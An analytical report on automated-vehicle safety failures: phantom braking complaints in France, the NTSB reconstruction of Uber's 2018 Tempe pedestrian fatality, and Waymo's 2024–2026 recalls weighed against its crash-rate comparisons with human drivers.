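- Virginie Banette's Dacia Sandero had months of trouble with its cruise control and warning lights. It then lit up all its warnings, stopped at the exit of a roundabout and would not restart.
- Lionel Cohen, who also spoke to the newspaper, had a new Cupra Formentor that stopped twice on a motorway. The seat belt tightened, the horn sounded, the windows closed and an emergency-call alarm went off. No fault or event was found in the car's records.

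Banette's case sounds more like an electrical fault than a misread road, because a false detection would not stop a car from restarting. Cohen's resembles a function in some cars that stops the vehicle when the driver seems unresponsive. If that guess is right, the error was about the driver, not the road. Only an examination of each car could confirm the cause, and anyone bringing a group complaint about "phantom braking" will have to separate these cases before proving any of them.

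Manufacturers dispute that there is a widespread defect. Stellantis, which makes Peugeots, said that emergency braking activates only when the driver fails to notice an obstacle or hazard, and that it is designed and approved solely for that. This explains what the system is for, but not whether it can be wrong. The Connexion reports that carmakers acknowledge sensors can mistake debris, reflections or overhead gantries for obstacles.

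As far as is known, the inquiry has not published any findings. The Connexion's *French driving updates* described it as still under way in August 2026. On 1 September, Breizh-Info's *Freinages fantômes* (2026) reported that a drivers' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, had criticised the government for its slow response.

### Established and suspected causes

In 2023 Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, wrote in the IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that nobody had anticipated phantom braking and that its cause was "still a mystery". She gave a shadow as an example of something that makes a car brake, and suggested that changing sun angles might explain why a car behaves differently on the same road at different times.

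The first part of her claim was too strong even then. Engineers had long discounted radar echoes from stationary objects to prevent false braking, so they expected some form of it. They may have been surprised by its scale, or by the new forms it took with cameras and neural networks.

The second part now holds up less well for the Teslas than for the Hondas and the French cars. The Tesla file has since linked the problem to one function, to sunny roads with shadows and, loosely, to the removal of radar. It also shows that reports fell after software changes. Much more is public than in 2023, but the cause is still not established, because NHTSA has not published an analysis that traces the braking in even one event to what the camera recorded. Very little has been added about the Hondas and the French cars.

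| Possible cause | Evidence so far | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows or low sun | Many Tesla complaints mention shadows; French investigators ask about both | Video and the detected object; repeating the drive at the same hour |
| Loss of radar as a second check | Matches the timing of some Tesla data | Events per mile with and without radar |
| Bridges, gantries or metal signs | A known weakness of radar; suspected in France | Radar data and the location of each event |
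| Camera or radar out of line after a repair | Suspected in France | A calibration check before anyone adjusts the car |
| Electrical or brake fault | Suggested by some French accounts | Stored fault codes and inspection of the parts |
| The driver braked or missed a real hazard | Honda's answer for some cases; possible in any single case | Brake-pedal record and video |

None of these is an established cause of the Honda or French cases. Li Auto's billboard crash has a firmer explanation because the company admitted the error. In the other cases, the carmaker has either disputed the fault or not published its explanation, and rules on what companies must report have not yet supplied the missing information.

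## The Uber test car that saw a pedestrian and did not brake, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental automated system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Far more is public about this crash than about any of the false braking cases, because Uber gave investigators the car's recordings. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses them to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

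The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, although the crash counts as a missed detection. The car did not brake partly because Uber had limited its automatic braking to avoid false activations.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars, and cameras facing in all directions, and none of them reported a fault. The car was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away.

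The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
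| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began a built-in one-second delay. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, having slowed slightly for a right turn on its route.

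### Why each new label erased her path

The software's prediction of an object's path depended heavily on the object's label. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned a goal to anything it labelled a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, normally to travel along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the software could predict a path from the person's measured movement as long as the label stayed "pedestrian".

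The software combined the goal with a record of where the object had been. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that record and started again. It changed Herzberg's label at least seven times and never classified her as a pedestrian.

She covered roughly 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, she was about 8.3 metres to the left of the point of impact 5.2 seconds before the collision and 6.7 metres to the left 4.2 seconds before it. Those two positions were enough to calculate that she would reach the car's path in another 4.2 seconds, at the same time as the car. The car could then have stopped comfortably, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. But 4.2 seconds before impact, the software changed her label from "other" to "vehicle" and so lost her earlier position.

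The lost history does not fully explain the wrong prediction. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, while Herzberg moved nearly 2 metres towards the car's lane, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it had assigned to her than to what the sensors had measured, although the NTSB notes that the prediction also used other factors.

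Uber's software located Herzberg correctly but mislabelled her. Because the software used the label to predict her path, the car behaved as if she were not going to cross. Li Auto's software had made the opposite error with the printed vans, labelling them correctly but putting them in the wrong place.

The NTSB reports do not give Uber's reason for discarding an object's history when its label changed. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the software has matched its readings to a different object, and the old positions would then produce a false speed and perhaps a false emergency. Treating unknown objects as stationary would similarly prevent braking for a roadside bush that seems to move because the readings are noisy. Both rules could have reduced false activations, but they also meant ignoring a real person whose label kept changing.

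The reports also do not explain why the labels changed so often. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, so either the software or the operators must usually have avoided them. The labels probably changed because a person on foot beside a bicycle has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist.

### Holding back the brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. It then braked up to those two limits if that would prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, and did not brake hard to make the crash less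 severe.

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the operator when the delay began, but according to the NTSB, it gave no alert then.

Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car perform needless extreme manoeuvres. This had some merit because many false detections vanish within a second. The fleet also had some reason to avoid sudden stops, since another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in automated mode from September 2016 to March 2018. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

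But during the one-second delay, the car travelled about 19 of the roughly 22 metres between it and Herzberg. The software could have needed less time to confirm the hazard if it had kept her tracking history, because an object that the sensors have followed for more than four seconds is unlikely to be a momentary error.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The software limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force it allowed. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph if it had started braking immediately. To stop from 44 mph within both limits, it needed about 41 metres, so the software had to predict the collision at least 2.1 seconds ahead, almost a second earlier than it did.

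Uber may also have had a commercial motive. Employees told Business Insider that the company had turned off emergency braking partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests this could have seemed safe because, with good safety drivers at the wheel, the passenger would hardly notice how often they stepped in. The NTSB's final report does not mention the ride, so the evidence for this motive is much weaker than the evidence for the concern about false alarms.

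### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove, but Uber's system switched it off when taking control. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. The radar interference is partly a false activation problem, since stray signals can look like obstacles.

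Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own collision-avoidance system on. The system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car did not need to stop completely. Volvo ran these tests itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

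Volvo's system would have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The outcomes differ mainly because Volvo's system would have braked hard straight away, which Uber's was not allowed to do. The NTSB concluded that in some respects Uber had replaced a production safety system with a weaker one.

Uber solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority when both commanded the brakes.

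### What an attentive driver would have seen

An attentive driver would have seen one object moving steadily towards the car's lane, which is reason enough to slow down, even if it was unclear at 100 metres whether the object was a cyclist or a person pushing something. On recognising a woman on foot, the driver would still have remembered where she had been a second earlier.

The pedestrian appears in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes her look much harder to see than she was. Four nights later, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres. That driver knew what to look for, so 194 metres is an upper limit for an unsuspecting driver.

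The NTSB made a more cautious estimate. The car was leaving a bend, where drivers tend to watch their own lane, so even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would have had 44 metres left and could have stopped by braking at about 4.6 metres per second squared, half of what the tyres allowed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start responding.

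Hackaday argued from the preliminary findings that no person could have braked in time. Its calculation started 1.3 seconds before impact, when the software determined that braking was needed, but a driver watching the road would have had no reason to wait that long.

### The operator as the safeguard

Uber relied on its operator to catch whatever the software missed. Operators had to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and they were not allowed to use a phone. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, nearly the whole time that the sensors were tracking Herzberg.

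The operator chose to break the rule, but researchers have known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this loss of attention "automation complacency" and cites studies in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. Making a system more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at detecting the failures that remain. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

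Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. This left the operator without a colleague who could also watch the road and might have objected to the operator's phone use.

The cars already had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule. It fired nine and retrained nine. Since it usually checked only after someone reported a problem, it probably missed others.

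In *Death By Uber 4*, Green criticises the NTSB for accepting that vigilance inevitably fades and then naming the operator as the probable cause. His criticism is fair as a point about design, because a safeguard that depends on perfect attention for a whole shift will eventually fail. It applies less well to someone watching a television show than to someone whose mind wandered. Still, Uber had caught enough operators on their phones to know that a rule and a poster would not stop phone use.

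### Perception, rules and company practice

The parts of the system that failed were of different kinds.

| What failed | Kind | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Mostly learned perception | Newer software labelled her a pedestrian in a simulation |
| A new label erased her history | Written rule | The software keeps all earlier positions |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Written rule | Crossing anywhere is a possible goal |
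| One-second delay in emergencies | Written rule | Removed in stages |
| No hard braking to soften a crash, and a slow build-up of force | Written rule | Brakes hard to soften a crash; force builds up four times as fast |
| Volvo's AEB switched off | Company decision | Stays on |
| One operator, seldom checked | Company practice | Two operators, and a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away |

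The NTSB does not identify exactly which parts used machine learning, but systems like this normally learn their labels from examples, and the reports describe the four items after the first as design choices. Only the first is a perception error of the kind that experiments with labelled pictures measure. Better perception would have hidden the flaws in the rules until the car met another object that was hard to label.

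### An organisational failure

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal (2019). He described the behaviour of both the software and the operator as "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

Evidence from before the crash strongly supports this view. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not account for them, so the company had recognised the hazard and left it to the operator. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving unit had a technical safety team but no operational safety division or formal safety plan. Uber's corporate values guided safety instead, and one of them was "We make bold bets". Five days before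 the crash, a manager warned top management about frequent accidents, as Sherman (2018) reports in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*. Efrati made the warning public in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

Some of this evidence is less relevant than it looks. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of the 37 recorded incidents, so the high accident count did not point to this fault. The unit also failed to enforce its drug-testing policy, which the NTSB treats as a sign of a poor safety culture. But investigators can find neglected rules after any fatal crash, and they found no evidence that drugs affected this operator.

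The organisational explanation is still the better one for why Herzberg died. Experimental software will make errors, and several independent safeguards could have caught this one. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time, and Volvo's automatic emergency braking would probably have prevented the collision or reduced its speed. Uber had weakened each safeguard for a reason that made sense on its own, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect. The organisational explanation is weaker on why the software predicted the wrong path. An engineer at a well-run company could have written the same tracking rule, though a good review would have been more likely to catch it.

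### Findings, recommendations and changes

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

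The NTSB made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads.
- NHTSA should evaluate those reports, including the plans for keeping operators attentive.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will manage crash risk and inattention.
- Arizona should have experts review each application before it grants a permit.
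- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber should finish building a formal safety management system.

The reports to NHTSA were voluntary at the time. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. Arizona had not changed its rules when the NTSB finished its work in November 2019, so another company could still test there as Uber had.

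Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It also set up a separate safety department and expected a full safety management system to take four to five years.

Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data from the crash. In this simulation, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software and could have tuned it to pass.

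Uber also reported that removing the delay had not caused more false alarms, but this does not show how often the car would brake for nothing at the speed it was doing in Tempe. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 28 metres from 44 mph, so at the lower speed the software can wait until an object is much closer, and easier to identify, before braking.

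## Waymo's recalls and its crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so there is no operator, as there was in Tempe, to catch what the software misses. By June 2026 the fleet had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes over the same distance. But between 2024 and 2026 the company filed eight recalls, mostly for errors that a competent driver would be unlikely to make.

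A recall in the US is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, and owners are normally told to have their cars repaired. Waymo owns all its cars, so its recall notices only inform the public of a software update, as Waymo (2024) explained after its first recall. In most cases the cars already had the update when Waymo filed the notice. The six notices filed from February 2024 to July 2026 describe the faulty behaviour, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank or marked it "not reported".

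### Two cars hit the same pickup

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along the central turning lane, where it should not have been, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

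When a pickup is towed backwards, its front wheels trail on the road. If they are turned, the pickup travels at a constant angle to the tow truck instead of following in line. Waymo's software predicted the motion of such a pickup wrongly. The filing does not include the prediction, but the software may have treated the pickup as a vehicle driving under its own power, which would soon have moved out of the lane. A driver would see that the pickup was attached to a tow truck and know that the two would keep moving together. As in the Uber crash, the car seems to have detected the object but misjudged where it would go.

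If one attentive driver in 100 would misjudge this scene, two drivers in a row would do so once in 10,000 times. Two cars with the same software would both collide almost as often as one would. Waymo fairly called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", but its rarity did not protect the second car while the same truck was still on the road.

### A pole, gates and chains

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company lists four conditions that had to hold together:

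- the pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge around it;
- the software had given the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car does not brake for a plastic bag. If so, this is another decision threshold, and the car will stop for leaves if it treats too few objects as harmless or hit a pole if it treats too many that way. On most streets the error would not have caused a crash, because a pole normally stands behind a kerb that the map marks. A driver can tell that a pole is solid without a score or a map. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

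Collisions with gates and chains took much longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven of them, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo then told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded. A thin chain across a driveway reflects few of the car's laser pulses, and people also drive into chains, especially at night. A skilled driver is less likely to hit a closed gate in daylight.

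Waymo says it had identified the problem before NHTSA asked. It finished updating the fleet in December 2024 but did not file the recall until May 2025, 29 months after the first collision NHTSA cited.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses.

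Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After this update, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. A driver knows from the lights that the bus is waiting for children. The feature had not caused this before the update, and the new prediction method may have worked well elsewhere, so testing each separately could have missed the fault.

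Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault.

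The update did not end the incidents. The Austin school district reported five more in November, although Waymo believed its cars were now better than human drivers at responding to school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

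Some later cases may have other causes. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an aggregated news report, describes a January 2026 incident in which a remote worker wrongly told a stopped car that no children were present, an error that a software update to the car would not correct.

### Floodwater, closed lanes and a police officer's hand

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that another empty car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. People drive into floods too, usually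 because they misjudge the depth, but the car on 20 April had detected the danger and responded too weakly. Waymo kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent fix.

The freeway errors are the clearest case of many cars making the same mistake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A driver knows that a line of cones closes a lane even where a car could fit between them.

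Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The last three came after Waymo had restricted operations on 6 November to prevent such incidents, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. Waymo still had no permanent remedy in late November.

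The other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car obeyed an officer's signal to stop. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing, in which Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the officer's command once it lost sight of the officer. A driver who has been told to wait keeps waiting when a passing vehicle hides the officer. Uber's software had made a similar error when it discarded Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her.

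### One program in thousands of cars

| Fault | Cars | First known incident | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 444 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
| Utility pole | 672 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | December 2022 | December 2024 |
| School buses | 3,067 | September 2025 | November 2025; incidents continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
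| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 2026 | June 2026; similar incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | None; no freeway driving |
| Hand signals | 4,488 | May 2026 | November 2026 |

In the picture experiments, two networks of different designs shared about seven in ten of their errors. Waymo's cars run copies of one program, so they should share nearly all of their errors, except where the cars' position, the light or sensor noise differs. Five cars in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area made the same kind of error on one day. The filing omits how many other cars met the same closures and drove correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate how consistent the error was.

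The fleet also adds miles quickly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance for automated cars, puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million more by June, or nearly 4 million a week. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 300 years to cover the fleet's weekly distance. If a new release contains a fault that appears once in a million miles, it will occur about four times a week across the fleet, while a single person with the same bad habit might never show it.

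This makes faults easier to find, and the repair can reach every car. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days in November 2025, faster than anyone could retrain as many human drivers. But the August 2025 release had spread the school bus fault just as widely. Each release also makes earlier mileage weaker evidence about the current cars, and even a large fleet needs a long time to prove a new version safe by mileage alone.

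### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of roads in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

The second figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three, where the human rate predicts about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99%. For injury crashes, with about 183 against an expected 1,024, the interval is roughly 79 to 85%. Both are rough calculations that treat the human rate as exact, although it is less certain than Waymo's count.

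The gains differ greatly between types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

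According to Waymo (2025), its researchers also found fewer crashes in an earlier paper, which covered 56.7 million miles and was accepted by a peer-reviewed journal. They reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025 companies had to report every contact to NHTSA, even a scrape, while people leave many crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read 736 crash reports and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 driverless Waymo crashes met that standard. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, with an interval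 of roughly 60 to 76% that allows only for chance.

### Which humans?

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives a reduction of only 35% in police-reportable crashes. The studies count different crashes and cover different years. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the average for the whole urban area. Busy central streets have more crashes, so Waymo's adjustment is sensible, but it makes the human rate an estimate from a model. Waymo's own injury crash rate is lower in San Francisco (0.67) than in Los Angeles (0.86), but most of the difference between its reported reductions in the two cities comes from the human rates, 6.71 in San Francisco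 and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%, so the correction accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so a new car with many sensors is bound to look good. They suspect the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). An insurance study covering 25.3 million miles partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Limiting the comparison to newer cars therefore changed the result little,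 though their drivers could still be distracted.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an older study, found almost no gap between Waymo's early driverless cars and people driving for Uber in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, and the Uber drivers had 15.5. Waymo had driven only about a million miles, so its rate came from about 14 crashes, too few to show a difference of the size reported later.

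Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, which is its most important omission for judging the recalls. It doesn't count a car driving through a freeway construction zone, or one that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The crash rates may therefore be correct and still leave out most of the events in the recall filings. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures and minor incidents, according to Infobae.

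### Struck from behind

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by less than the total becomes a larger share of what remains, so the larger share does not mean that Waymo has more rear-end crashes.

In most rear-end crashes involving a Waymo car, another driver probably hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were struck from behind only 40% less often. Software that tracks the car ahead at all times can nearly eliminate crashes into that car, but being struck from behind depends mostly on the driver behind.

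Dividing the rate of striking others by the rate of being struck also gives a check that doesn't depend on counting miles. PARTS similarly used cars struck from behind to estimate exposure to traffic. Waymo's rate of striking others is 9% of the human rate and its rate of being struck is 60%, so its ratio of striking to being struck is 85% lower than the human ratio. Missing police reports affect both kinds of crash, so they should distort this ratio less than they distort either rate alone.

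If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, they should be hit more often than cars driven by people, but overall they are not. One mild warning sign is that the paper on 56.7 million miles found a slight increase in Phoenix, according to ScienceBlog. A car that brakes earlier than people expect can surprise the driver behind even when it is obeying the law.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a "nominal safe driver" as a standard in addition to averages. It chose this standard in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), rejecting a test against drivers at their worst because its software's safety would then never be in question. Waymo's later computer model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This driver is close to the reference driver, but the model mainly describes how quickly such a person reacts.

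In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and Waymo argued that an attentive person would have done worse, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports. The argument is plausible, because slowing that much at 8 metres per second squared takes about 3.2 metres, and someone who braked equally hard but started 0.3 seconds later would have hit her at about 15 mph.

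But the model takes the car's speed as given. If the car had been travelling at 10 mph and had braked at the same point, it would have stopped in 1.3 metres. A careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might well have chosen that speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time, which a model of reaction time cannot be used to determine.

### Total harm or the kind of error

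Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, wants to judge these cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video, Smart Cities Dive reports. The available figures support his view. The filings and reports describe 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026. Even if each had carried a one in ten chance of a serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries would be 2.4. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 55 crashes with serious injuries on city streets. Rejecting the whole fleet because its errors look strange would mean accepting many more injuries from familiar kinds of crashes.

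One argument for looking beyond the fleet's average crash record is that other people have planned their own safety around the errors human drivers make. A road crew puts out cones and signs because nearly all drivers understand them, and adds a heavy truck as a barrier for the few who are drunk or asleep. Police slow a freeway with a rolling roadblock, driving across its lanes, because drivers do not try to go round them. Hogan makes this point about the rolling roadblock in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A worker standing behind cones cannot tell from the fleet's average whether the next car will drive through them, and bears that risk without having chosen to ride in the car.

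An error shared by many cars can also do more harm when they all make it at once. One stalled car is a nuisance, but dozens can close streets to ambulances. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. HeadTopics reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Crash statistics don't include such stalls unless they lead to a collision.

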